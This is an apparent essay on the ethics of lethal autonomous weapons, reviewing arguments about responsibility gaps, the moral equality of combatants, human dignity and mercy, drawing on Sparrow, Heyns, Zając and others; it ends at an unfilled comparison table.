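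*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers three candidates for the blame in such cases and rejects them all. Sparrow, a philosopher who later helped develop the minotaur argument, uses the example of an aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers, but his reasoning also applies to the hospital case.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But here they disclosed the weapon's limits, so the army took on the risk when it used the weapon anyway. Sparrow adds that a machine able to learn will eventually act in ways its makers can't predict or control. Blaming them for those acts would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

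Armies usually prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if an autonomous aircraft itself chose to attack a hospital, the commander would be punished for a choice they didn't make. This becomes less fair as machines become more autonomous.

The remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow thinks that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. The suffering must be real enough that people would feel they had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Scrapping a robot does not meet this standard unless the robot can suffer. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

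If all three fail, nobody is responsible for the deaths at the hospital, and there is a responsibility gap. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what reasons he or she had. He concludes that armies should not use such machines, because using them would wrong either the victims or an officer who is unfairly blamed. He did not apply this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he thought comparable to other long-range weapons. He was concerned with machines in a gray area between tools and full moral agents, where he also places child soldiers.

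Much depends on what it means to say that the aircraft chose the hospital. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious. The software applied an association it had learned from data. Nobody wrote a rule about generators, so the programmers' instructions do not fully explain the strike. But if the commander's connection to the strike is weak, it is mainly because the commander did not know what the software had learned, and law and morality already have ways of judging people who act without knowing enough.

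### The fault of sending it

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that whoever sends an unpredictable weapon into a city is already to blame. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist in ordinary life. When two ten-year-olds murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, the killers were too young to be fully responsible, and if their parents could not have foreseen the crime, nobody was fully responsible. But Simpson and Müller deny that armies can use this excuse. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who lacks the competence for it is negligent, just as it would be negligent to hand a learner driver the car keys and stay at home.

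*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* reaches a similar conclusion, treating any gap as the result of the institution's choice. If commanders cannot reliably understand a system in its intended setting, they must not use it, and those who authorize it anyway are culpable. On this view, the strike was foreseeable enough for blame, because anyone could have predicted that a weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules would eventually hit something protected, even though nobody could have predicted that it would hit this hospital.

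This argument is convincing for an aircraft that keeps learning in the field. It is less convincing if the army froze the software, tested it in thousands of realistic trials and used it only in places like those in the trials, but the aircraft still bombed a hospital because of a rare combination of signals. In that case, the commander would not have entrusted the task to something known to be incompetent.

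Simpson and Müller treat this as an engineering problem. A bridge must be strong enough for the conditions its builders should reasonably plan for. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. They call the required degree of reliability the *tolerance level*. For autonomous weapons, they require the risk of unjust death for civilians to be lower than it would be in operations by an all-human force, and as low as technology allows. If engineers, regulators and commanders have all met these standards, nobody is to blame for a remaining failure, though someone may still owe compensation.

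Autonomous aircraft can fail the first condition even if they make fewer mistakes per attack than human crews, because the army may use them more often. Suppose human crews wrongly hit a protected building in 10 of every 1,000 attacks, and the autonomous aircraft do so in 4. If the aircraft are so cheap that the army makes 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000, there will be 20 mistakes rather than 10. Simpson and Müller measure the risk from whole operations, so these aircraft would fail their test unless the extra attacks reduced the danger to civilians in some other way, perhaps by ending the war sooner.

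Simpson and Müller thus admit a small gap in responsibility, but Sparrow's argument may allow for it. He accepts that nobody can justly be blamed for some accidents in war. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. If blameless failures are rare, and armies can show that they are, his principle does not clearly rule out the weapons.

### Degrees of fault

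Commanders can be at fault to different degrees, and Ohlin thinks international criminal law handles some of these better than others.

Suppose the commander wanted the hospital destroyed and used the aircraft to do it. Existing law covers this through indirect perpetration, in which a person commits a crime through somebody or something else. An Israeli court took a similar view of Adolf Eichmann, finding that he had driven the Nazi machinery of murder and was not just a cog in it. Many legal systems once required the human instrument to be innocent, as a child or an insane person would be. The International Criminal Court's statute does not, so a commander can be guilty whether or not the machine is an agent. This also weakens Sparrow's assumption that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does, since Eichmann and the people who carried out his orders could all be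 guilty of the same murders.

A more likely case is a commander who has read that the software sometimes confuses hospitals with depots and recklessly launches the aircraft anyway. The court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Even if it is, international law has no equivalent of manslaughter, so the reckless commander would be guilty of the same crime as one who meant to kill the patients.

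Ohlin considers it unsatisfactory to let the reckless commander go unpunished. Convicting the commander as an accomplice would reflect the commander's lesser guilt, but an accomplice has to help a principal offender, and the only possible principal here is the aircraft. A separate, less serious offense of recklessly committing an international crime would avoid that problem. Ohlin calls this a modest change but doubts that the court's member states will adopt it.

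In the original example, the commander did not know of the risk to hospitals, so a new offense of recklessness might not apply. Crootof's proposal to make states strictly liable would apply, because it requires no fault. Ohlin notes that Crootof calls such wrongs "war torts" and that she makes the proposal partly because international criminal law often does not punish mere negligence. The families would receive money and perhaps an official account of what happened, but they would not necessarily learn that any particular person had done wrong.

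Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy, any more than a father who offers to serve his son's sentence for theft becomes a thief. But a general who had accepted this responsibility would have a strong reason to insist on better tests.

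Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, draws on the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people who did not pull the trigger. The US Navy, for instance, may relieve a captain who was asleep when the ship collided with another. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* explains that such officers lose their posts for failing to build a crew that can act responsibly without them. An air force could apply the same standard to the general who put the aircraft into service. Relieving officers of command requires less proof of guilt than imprisoning them, so it suits cases in which many people each made a small mistake.

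### Blame inside a human-machine team

In the hospital case, people and machine act separately, since the commander launches the aircraft and waits. In a team, they exchange information until the attack, and it may be unclear what each contributed. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy because uncrewed sensor drones have classified the vehicles as military. The convoy turns out to be carrying refugees, and Walker-Munro and Assaad point out that having a human in the loop did not prevent the mistake.

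Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that liability should depend on how the people and machines in a team interact. In the convoy case, it would depend on what the pilot and the drones communicated to each other. If the drones sent only the word "hostile" and the pilot had ten seconds to decide, blaming the pilot would create a moral crumple zone. If they also sent a video in which children were visible, and the pilot never opened it, the pilot is largely at fault. The pilot may also have contributed to the mistake earlier, for example by telling the drones to look for trucks heading south on a road that refugees were using.

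An investigator would therefore need records of both sides of the exchange. Walker-Munro and Assaad also separate civil liability, which usually leads to compensation, from criminal liability, which can lead to prison. The refugees' families might have a good claim against the state even if no one had committed a crime.

### The moral equality of combatants

All of this concerns wrongful killings. Most soldiers who die in battle are lawful targets, and some philosophers think a machine would wrong even these soldiers by killing them.

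Their argument starts from the *moral equality of combatants*. Barry and Christie, in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, describe this as the doctrine that combatants on both sides have equal moral status as long as they obey the norms on how to fight. Under this doctrine, a soldier in an invading army may shoot at the defenders, and the defenders may shoot back, even if the invasion is unjust. The blame for the invasion falls on the leaders who ordered it.

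The philosopher Michael Walzer gave the doctrine of moral equality its best-known modern form. According to *Killing in war and the moral equality thesis*, Jeff McMahan objects that killing for an immoral purpose cannot be justified. A bank robber does not gain a right to shoot a guard who draws a gun, and it is not obvious why an invader should gain a right to shoot a defender. Barry and Christie hold that combatants on the two sides sometimes have equal status, but not always. An argument against autonomous weapons that depends on moral equality is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects the doctrine altogether.

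### A permission between persons

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins explain the moral equality of soldiers by comparing soldiers with citizens and police. People have a duty to support just institutions that protect others. One way to do this is to give up the right not to be arrested, but only when the officers follow the rules. Tourists have the same duty toward the police of the country they are visiting.

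Volunteers on each side of a war give up their right not to be attacked and gain permission to attack the enemy. They sign no such agreement, but Skerker and colleagues think it describes the role soldiers take on when they enlist. An enemy soldier who kills a volunteer within the rules of war does the volunteer no wrong, but an ordinary civilian who did the same would.

Only a being that can have duties can receive this kind of permission. It must be able to recognize moral reasons, restrain itself because of them, and appreciate the value of a human life. Skerker and colleagues think people come to appreciate that value by having a life to lose and projects that matter to them, and then realizing that everyone else does too. They do not believe a machine could do this.

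On this account, soldiers cannot give a machine permission to kill them, and an enemy commander cannot transfer to a machine the permission that soldiers gave to human beings. Similarly, a business executive who may negotiate for a company cannot hand that authority to a seven-year-old daughter. A soldier killed by such a machine is therefore wronged, even if it attacks only armed enemies and never breaks a rule. Skerker and colleagues say the same about sending trained dogs or children into battle.

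They offer this argument to explain why many people find killing by robots repugnant, and do not claim that the wrong always outweighs the lives such weapons might save. One of the three does not find being killed by a robot any worse than being killed by a terrorist.

Skerker and colleagues accept that a simple machine is a tool and that a person does the killing. A critic might add that a machine able to follow all the moral rules of war must be a moral agent, and that soldiers can therefore give it permission. They reject this because soldiers break the rules not only when they judge badly what matters morally, but also when they mistake a camera for a gun or react too slowly. A machine with better sensors and faster reactions could break fewer rules than a soldier does, even if it couldn't make moral judgments.

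### The objection from distance

Long-range weapons create a difficulty for this argument. A missile officer on a submarine may never see the people who die, yet few think this alone wrongs them. Skerker and colleagues reply that the officer still makes the targeting decision and can grapple with its gravity, knowing that the targets value their lives just as the officer does.

They mean reciprocity of duties, not of danger. Others are more concerned with danger, and *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* warns that when only one side is at risk, killing may become a matter of following procedures. But a drone pilot thousands of miles from the fighting faces almost no danger from the people below and is still as capable of having duties as they are. If mutual danger were necessary, the objection would apply to much of modern warfare, not just to autonomous weapons.

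But the reply about the missile officer also helps the person who launches an autonomous weapon. An artillery officer who shells a grid square and a commander who sends a machine to find enemy soldiers inside it both act without picking out individuals, and both can understand that the people who die will be human beings. Skerker and colleagues would say that the machine, unlike the shells, selects the people it kills, so the commander no longer counts as targeting them. Yet because it selects, a good machine might spare a soldier who is trying to surrender, whereas shells would kill him along with everyone else in the square.

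In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard denies that the machine makes a decision. As Skerker and colleagues summarize his view, the machine carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it, and its designers are responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a reciprocal relation with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise, an elderly engineer could become a fair target for having worked on an aircraft thirty years earlier. That is a good reason not to put designers in the soldier's moral position, but it does not rule out putting the commander who launches the weapon there.

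Another of their comparisons suggests a way to defend the commander. They say that a client who shows private papers to an accountant has not agreed to let the accountant send them to another firm. But accountants also run such papers through software, and few clients feel betrayed, because the accountant checks the return and signs it. What a permission covers seems to depend on what the person giving it has reason to accept. Soldiers on both sides might have reason to accept machines that were better than people at sparing the wounded, if a commander had set narrow limits on each attack. They would have much less reason to accept a machine ordered to kill any armed person in a valley for the next month, because a commander would have decided almost nothing about the later deaths.

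### What greater capability could change

A machine's capability alone could lead its opponents to treat it as a combatant. The better it maneuvers, hides and adapts, the more they will need to think about what it is trying to do, and they can do so without settling whether it has a mind.

A more capable machine can also make people more accountable for what it does. A machine that behaves predictably, keeps good records and warns its operator when a target differs from those in its tests causes fewer deaths that nobody could have foreseen. But greater capability cannot make an army appoint a responsible officer or publish what went wrong. It also would not make the machine itself accountable, because a robot could explain clearly why it bombed a hospital and still have nothing to lose from a guilty verdict.

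Some of the conditions for reciprocity already look easier to meet. Skerker and colleagues doubted that a machine could tell moral rules from the rules of a game or of matching shirts and ties, but today's language models can explain the difference well. Skerker and colleagues could reply that a machine can explain the difference without feeling the force of a moral rule. Tests of skill are a poor way to settle that question because they measure what a machine does, not whether anything matters to it.

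If engineers built a machine that valued its own existence, understood what it took from the people it killed, and could suffer for having done wrong, it might meet the conditions for both blame and reciprocity. But as Sparrow points out, its owners would then have to care about its death as they care about a soldier's, which would undermine one of the main reasons for building it, to spare soldiers.

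## The argument from human dignity

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that a machine wrongs the soldiers it kills because they never gave it permission to kill them. That argument covers only people who have joined a war. Many opponents of autonomous weapons make a broader claim based on human dignity, the worth every person has by being human. Soldiers keep this worth when they become lawful targets, and the civilians near them have it too.

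### Three premises

The main argument runs as follows:

1. Killing a person respects that person's dignity only if whoever decides on the killing can grasp what a life is worth.
2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. In an autonomous attack, the machine decides.

If all three are true, an autonomous attack on a person violates that person's dignity even when it is lawful and hits the right target.

The philosopher Peter Asaro gave an early version of this argument in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He held that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged the force morally and legally legitimate. He wanted that judgment "in each and every case", even if an army's machines could follow the law of war.

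Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, took the concern to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He developed the argument over the next four years. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he argues that even if machines can choose targets as well as people do, they should not, because they do not understand the importance of life or what it means to take it. He adds that someone facing a machine loses even the hope of mercy.

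Heyns supports the argument with comparisons. He thinks people would refuse to let a computer act as a criminal judge, even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a human's. He also compares autonomous weapons to mandatory death sentences, which human rights bodies condemn because a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. But a court has to judge the individual defendant, who is already in custody, whereas the law of war, as Heyns notes, lets commanders attack people as members of a category.

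Another of Heyns's comparisons may weaken his argument. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defense minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because this would violate the passengers' dignity. Heyns objects that the legislature was deciding on deaths in advance. But under that law a minister who understood the value of a life would have made the final decision on the day, and the court still found a violation. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that a thoughtful human decision protects dignity.

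Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a practical reason to favor the dignity argument. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by Rosert and Sauer, points out that if campaigners oppose the weapons only because machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the weapons become acceptable once machines can. The dignity objection would still apply even if better sensors solved that problem.

### Deaths that nobody considered individually

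If respect for human dignity requires someone to weigh each victim's life, most killing in modern war lacks that respect. An artillery crew shelling a trench knows nothing about the people in it. A cruise missile aimed at a barracks kills whoever is asleep there, and the soldier who laid a mine may be dead by the time it goes off. In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, Adam Saxton (2016) asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with much more dignity than soldiers killed by autonomous guns would.

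A defender of the argument can reply that the gunner was at least *able* to grasp what the lives in the trench were worth, even if he was not thinking about it. This reply saves the premise, but it makes the victims' dignity depend on an ability that the gunner did not use and that changed nothing about how they died.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that whoever takes a life must truly understand its value and take into account the worth of the individual victim. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, replies that very few soldiers in history can have met this standard, even among those who fought well in a just cause. No court or commander could check whether they had, because nobody can see into a soldier's mind. He concludes that enemies have a right to certain treatment but no right to be thought of in a certain way.

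The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that a soldier's state of mind does matter. They imagined a sociopath who obeys every rule of war and is certain to keep doing so, and they expected people to still object to sending him into combat. Zając suspects that people object because they doubt he would keep obeying the rules. Real sociopaths are unpredictable, while a well-tested machine might not be. He adds that if the man is defending his country against an invasion, it would be strange to tell him to stop fighting until his motives improve. That seems right about the sociopath's actions, though it is still reasonable to think worse of him than of a soldier who hates killing.

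Asaro has also suggested that people who are killed deserve a valid reason. Saxon (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that this requirement would rewrite the law of war, which has never required soldiers to give their enemies reasons. Civilians who die in a proportionate attack will probably never learn why it was launched. Asaro could answer that a reason must exist even if the victim never hears it. But an autonomous attack can have a reason too, such as that the target was a tank crew advancing on a town.

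Heyns's requirement is less strict than Docherty's. He wants human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot. An artillery barrage can meet this requirement if the officer who ordered it considered whether it was necessary. A carefully planned autonomous attack can also meet it, which is a difficulty for opponents of autonomous weapons.

### Acting as a responsible combatant would

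The premise that a machine cannot grasp the worth of a life seems easier to defend. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) argued that an inanimate machine could not truly respect a life or comprehend its loss. Today's language models can explain why a death is terrible, but that does not show that the death matters to them. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (Haiden, 2025) therefore treats the problem as one of consciousness.

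In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, the philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022) sets a standard of "basic respect" for actions in a just war. An action meets it if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimizes incidental harm to them. A machine therefore shows basic respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would, regardless of what, if anything, it understands. In 2022 Kahn thought that machines could rarely if ever match well-trained, conscientious soldiers at telling combatants from civilians.

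Kahn tests the standard on an officer who has to capture a position. At first, the officer can use either a company that the officer expects to attack civilians or advanced machines that distinguish civilians from combatants very reliably. Kahn thinks the officer is allowed to use the machines, and must use them if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale atrocities. In his last version, a well-disciplined company is also available, but the machines are still less likely to hit civilians. Kahn again concludes that the officer must use the machines, because respect for dignity requires it.

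Kahn takes seriously the feeling that something is wrong with using robots to kill people. He imagines a university that sends a robot into a derelict building to kill disease-carrying vermin. Few people would mind, but many would object to sending a robot to kill human beings, perhaps because it expresses contempt for them. Kahn is willing to suppose that it does. He then distinguishes violations of basic dignity, such as torture and enslavement, which damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life, from less serious ones. He counts needlessly endangering civilians as a basic violation, but not contempt for an enemy soldier, because the contempt by itself takes nothing further from someone the army may lawfully kill. When protecting civilians conflicts with avoiding this contempt, he gives priority to protecting civilians.

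This proposal challenges the first premise, because Kahn denies that killing respectfully requires understanding the worth of a life. He can still accept the second premise, that a machine has no such understanding.

An opponent might say that outward conduct is not enough, since a nurse who despises a patient wrongs him even if the care is perfect. But that wrong depends on the nurse's attitude, and a machine has none. Any contempt in an autonomous attack must belong to the people who chose to use the machine. They may have chosen it to spare nearby civilians, which is hard to describe as contempt for human life.

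### Whose decision it was

Those who regard the machine as a tool reject the third premise. They say that the person who launched the weapon decided on the attack and can grasp what a life is worth. Adam Saxton points out that a commander still has to decide to field a South Korean sentry gun that can fire by itself.

Heyns accepts more autonomy in weapons than his phrase "death by algorithm" suggests. He says that if a machine uses facial recognition to find a particular person, whoever entered that person as a target has made the distinction. He also imagines an enemy commander inside a building with several civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful, but a small autonomous weapon could enter and attack only the commander. Heyns thinks people could keep meaningful control over this weapon, since they identify the target, confine the weapon to the building and program it to strike soon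 after launch. The objection from dignity would then not arise, although he would still want to know how likely armies were to misuse such weapons elsewhere.

His argument therefore applies to autonomous weapons that people do not adequately control, which are only some of the weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. How many it covers depends on how much of each attack the person who launched the weapon really decided.

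The premise may also be false because nobody, human or machine, decided on this particular death. Opponents could then drop the claim that a machine decides and say that nobody should die in an attack unless a person has decided on that death. This version has the advantage of avoiding the question of whether software makes decisions. But it brings back the problem of the artillery crew, who did not decide on the death of anyone in particular. It would also condemn incidental deaths in ordinary bombing, where a commander accepts that some civilians may die without knowing who they will be.

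A less demanding version might require a person to decide on each *attack*, knowing roughly who will be in the area and when. This would allow shelling a trench or sending a weapon after one formation of tanks that afternoon, but not ordering a weapon to hunt for fighters across a province until further notice. This version is close to what Heyns wants, and it is defensible. It is also nearly the same as requiring human control, which has good justifications other than dignity.

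### People as objects and as data

In another version of the argument, Heyns writes that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object that has to be destroyed, and literally to the "0's and 1's" of digital code. This version goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that people have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral principles, and that nobody may treat them merely as means.

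The lawyer Ozlem Ulgen makes a fuller Kantian case, and Amanda Sharkey (2019) summarizes several of its points in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. Ulgen argues that the weapons treat people as disposable objects and undermine the equality of persons, since the users are out of danger while the targets face more of it. Ulgen also argues that the weapons weaken the duty not to harm others, and that the constant threat of attack causes psychological harm. Elsewhere Ulgen says that respect for dignity means not letting technology diminish people's autonomy and capacity to reason.

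The coalition Stop Killer Robots calls a related process "digital dehumanisation". It means turning people into data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. On this view, a weapon that attacks anyone who matches a sensor profile is the extreme case of the same process that occurs when software wrongly flags a family for benefit fraud.

Much of this argument also applies to other weapons, including drones, whose pilots are out of danger too. People who approve strikes often see a symbol and coordinates, which are also data, and an antipersonnel mine reduces its victim to a weight on a pressure plate. Opponents of mines might welcome the comparison with autonomous weapons, but a drone pilot's commander would object to having drones included.

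Zając rejects the idea that soldiers in combat become mere objects. An army attacks an enemy soldier as a threat, and must stop as soon as he surrenders or can no longer fight. A machine might treat people as mere threats less often than soldiers do, because it can take risks to capture someone when a frightened soldier would shoot. One can add that Kant's phrase fits this case badly. To use someone merely as a means is to get something out of him, as a slave owner does, whereas an army that attacks a machine gunner would be just as well off if he had stayed at home.

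The complaint about data is stronger when a weapon selects people by description instead of by what they have done. A weapon that attacks people firing rifles at it responds to their actions, while one that attacks men between certain ages who carry phones and visit a particular house responds to a statistical resemblance. It was also wrong when people drew up target lists this way by hand, but software makes it easy to apply the practice to thousands of people in a week. The remedy would be to limit which descriptions anyone may use, or to keep autonomous weapons from targeting people at all. Either rule could still permit ship defenses.

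### Respect as a relation between persons

In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016) moves from his earlier argument about responsibility to one about respect. He follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that even killing in war must remain a relation between persons. On this view, an attacker has to acknowledge the enemy's humanity and direct the attack at whatever makes that person a combatant. Sparrow believes that when a machine does the killing, no such relation exists between the attacker and the person killed.

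Zając answers that attackers today hardly ever have a relationship with the people they attack. A submarine crew has no more of one with the sailors on the ship it sinks than a machine would. He also finds it odd to ask the victims of an invasion to form a relationship with the invaders before they may shoot back. As for acknowledging what makes someone a combatant, he argues that a machine that follows the law has to track exactly those features and stop attacking when they disappear. An early draft of Sparrow's paper spoke of treating people like vermin, but Zając replies that the comparison fails because nobody offers vermin a chance to surrender.

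Nagel's idea is easier to defend if the relation can be indirect. Someone who sends a machine against a particular unit, for a reason that unit could understand, may be addressing its members as enemies, but someone who leaves a machine in a forest to kill whoever comes by is not. But then whether there is a relation depends on how people use the machine, so an autonomous attack can sometimes involve one.

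Sparrow's second argument concerns what an act means to other people. Convention partly determines what counts as respect. Societies differ about how to treat a corpse, for example, but anyone who deliberately breaks the local rules insults the dead and their families. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill expresses profound disrespect, and that this feeling is reason enough to seek a ban.

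There is some evidence for the feeling. In an Ipsos survey published in 2021, about 61 percent of respondents opposed using autonomous weapons in war. Two-thirds of those opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is roughly 40 percent of all respondents, which is a lot of people but not a settled convention. Agreeing with a survey statement is also weaker than feeling revulsion. A convention can still give armies a reason to hold back, just as they have a reason to bury enemy dead according to the enemy's customs. But the reason is fairly weak, and most people would set it aside if following the convention meant more civilians would die.

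### The chance of mercy

In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler caught up with a crippled American B-17 bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns tells the story to show what autonomous weapons would take away. At present, he says, an attack must be lawful, and a human being must also think it warranted. Sometimes a soldier decides that an attack is "lawful, but it's awful", and does not carry it out. With an autonomous weapon, only the legal requirement remains.

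Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He thinks the *hope* of mercy still matters, because people need some optimism, and a world where machines may lawfully kill without any possibility of relenting is bleaker for everyone.

Mercy here means sparing someone whom the law would allow one to kill. It differs from accepting a surrender, which the law already requires. Zając considers the argument from mercy the only argument from dignity that does not reduce to some other argument, but he thinks it is too weak to justify a ban.

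Zając's main objection is that mercy can cause harm, often to someone other than the person who shows it. During the Confederate evacuation of Richmond in 1865, the Union general Ulysses Grant saw enemy troops crowding across a bridge and did not have the heart to turn his artillery on them. He expected to capture them soon anyway. Over the following week, those troops fought his own men in some of the most desperate fighting of the war, and Grant worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. Zając notes that Grant, as commanding general, could estimate such risks fairly accurately, but a private hardly ever can. He concludes that low-ranking soldiers on the just side of a war probably do more harm than good on average when they spare enemies who are still fighting.

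That may be too harsh a view of mercy, which sometimes requires very little. Saxon quotes a Prussian officer outside Paris in 1871 whose superiors had ordered troops to shoot angry civilians as a last resort. He preferred to go out and hit a few of them with the flat of his sword. No rule required him to do that. A machine with the same orders might also have held its fire until the last resort, but someone would have had to think of the alternative in advance.

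Zając recognizes that child soldiers are his hardest case. He takes an example from Paul Scharre, whose small unit was watching a village in Afghanistan when the Taliban used a child of about six to spot the unit's position. Killing the child might have protected the mission, but the soldiers never treated it as an option. A machine might have treated the child like any other fighter unless someone had programmed it to make an exception.

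Zając replies that armies can write such exceptions. Children are short, which makes them easier to recognize than many other protected people, and a commander who risks only machines is freer to order a capture or the use of non-lethal weapons. Human soldiers alongside the machine could also switch it to manual control. These are good answers for cases that somebody has foreseen, but mercy is most valuable in cases that nobody has.

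He also predicts that armies would soon stop sending poorly trained conscripts against such machines, much as they gave up cavalry charges after the machine gun. The war in Ukraine gives reason to doubt this, since both sides continue to send infantry into areas that armed drones patrol.

It is also hard to see how anyone could have a *right* to mercy. If enemy soldiers had one, Stigler would only have been doing his duty, and every pilot who shot down a damaged bomber would have violated somebody's dignity. People might reasonably claim instead that armies should leave room for mercy. A commander can do that by ensuring that a person can call off an attack, or by having the machine set to hold fire in more cases than the law requires.

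### Those who hand over the decision

Some versions of the argument are about the dignity of the people who use the weapon. Heyns holds that dignity includes making moral choices and taking responsibility for their results. If a machine does the killing, soldiers and the citizens in whose name they fight lose the chance to do either. He also fears that societies that no longer have killing on their conscience will try less hard to prevent wars.

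Saxon goes further and argues that the whole objection concerns the living, not the dead. He notes that international courts usually distinguish killing from attacks on dignity. In 2001 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity, a crime that mainly concerns humiliation and degradation. By that standard, he argues, an otherwise lawful attack does not violate the victim's dignity merely because a machine carried it out. But a court's definition of one crime does not settle a moral question, and the German court that ruled on the hijacked airliner treated life as the basis of dignity.

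Saxon is more worried about speed. Autonomous weapons will fight faster than people can think, so soldiers and officers will have fewer chances to reflect on hard choices. Because people develop judgment by using it, he argues, letting machines take over decisions that involve important values will gradually deprive the people responsible for war of the opportunity and the ability to reason about it, and this violates their own dignity.

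The practical part of this worry is convincing, but it is less clear that officers who get out of practice suffer an indignity. People routinely hand important decisions to others, such as surgeons and pilots, without becoming less than persons. Someone who spends a week deciding where a weapon may search and what it must leave alone has used more moral judgment than a gunner who fires on command. Heyns agrees that autonomous weapons under meaningful human control could increase people's control over the results of their actions, and so enhance their dignity.

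The argument also seems to rank the wrongs oddly. If a machine kills someone unjustly, the harm to the operator's moral development is real, but the killing is the more serious wrong.

### Doubts about the concept

The word "dignity" has so many uses that it invites suspicion. People say that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that nobody can take a person's dignity away. Philosophers resolve the contradiction by distinguishing the worth that everyone always has from the kinds of dignity that people can lose, such as social standing and self-respect. Ethik und Militär's *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics* (2024) also distinguishes the formal claim that everyone has dignity from material accounts of what dignity consists of. Governments readily agree on the formal claim, but it implies nothing about weapons.

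The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher made the most detailed criticism in 2016. He objected to "inflationary" uses of the word "dignity", of which Zając lists three. Some writers apply dignity to humanity as a whole when it belongs to individuals. Others call every serious wrong a violation of dignity, and still others use the word to express disgust and end the discussion. For Birnbacher, dignity stands for a short list of basic rights, including the right not to be severely humiliated and the rights to a minimum of freedom and to relief from suffering.

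By that standard, Birnbacher thought, autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians through fear. People living under unpredictable machines that may mistake them for fighters could suffer mental pain comparable to torture. But remotely controlled drones can cause the same fear. Birnbacher left soldiers out because they are active participants in the war. Zając considers this a mistake, since the law already protects soldiers against treachery and unnecessary suffering, and they could in principle have further rights about how they die.

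Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat writing on the ICRC's law blog in 2018, considered two meanings of dignity. If dignity is a value that comes from people's ability to make their own choices, every weapon that kills someone attacks it, and autonomous weapons are no worse than rifles. If dignity is a high rank that all human beings share, as the philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued, being killed by a lower kind of entity might be an insult. But then bacteria and wild animals that kill people would violate their dignity too, which seems absurd.

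The example of bacteria is less decisive than it looks, because usually nobody spreads them deliberately. If a general spread plague in a city, the victims might well feel that the way they died was an added insult. Still, Pop is right that campaigners rarely rely on rank and seldom explain how dignity is violated. She recommends dropping the term "dignity" from the debate until people agree on what it means.

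Amanda Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons and believes they violate human dignity, but she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. She argues that other weapons also violate it and that people disagree about what it means. She cites a South Korean university that faced a boycott over its work on military AI. Its president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", which sounded good but left unclear which projects the university would give up. Sharkey grants that the word is an effective rallying cry, but she would combine it with arguments about the law, human judgment and the risk of war.

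Sharkey's favorite argument is that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and lack the understanding to judge proportionality. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2019 and may weaken further, as Rosert and Sauer feared. Technology cannot refute the argument from dignity, but critics can doubt that it has a definite meaning. Sharkey's advice to use several arguments is therefore sensible. Pop's advice to drop the word "dignity" altogether probably goes too far, since human rights treaties and national constitutions already use it. Campaigners could follow the spirit of Pop's advice by always naming the person wronged and what was done to them.

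### Two strikes on a mortar crew

Suppose two drone strikes each hit a crew of four soldiers who are firing a mortar at a town from an orchard. The strikes use the same kind of drone and the same kind of missile. Each strike is lawful, kills all four soldiers at once, and has a 2 percent risk of hitting a nearby farmer.

In one strike, an officer handling six requests at once sees a thermal image with a box around the mortar and approves the attack after eight seconds. In the other, a commander has ordered the drone to attack any mortar that fires from the valley within the next hour, and the software selects this one.

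| Version of the argument | Strike approved by the hurried officer | Strike selected by software |
|---|---|---|
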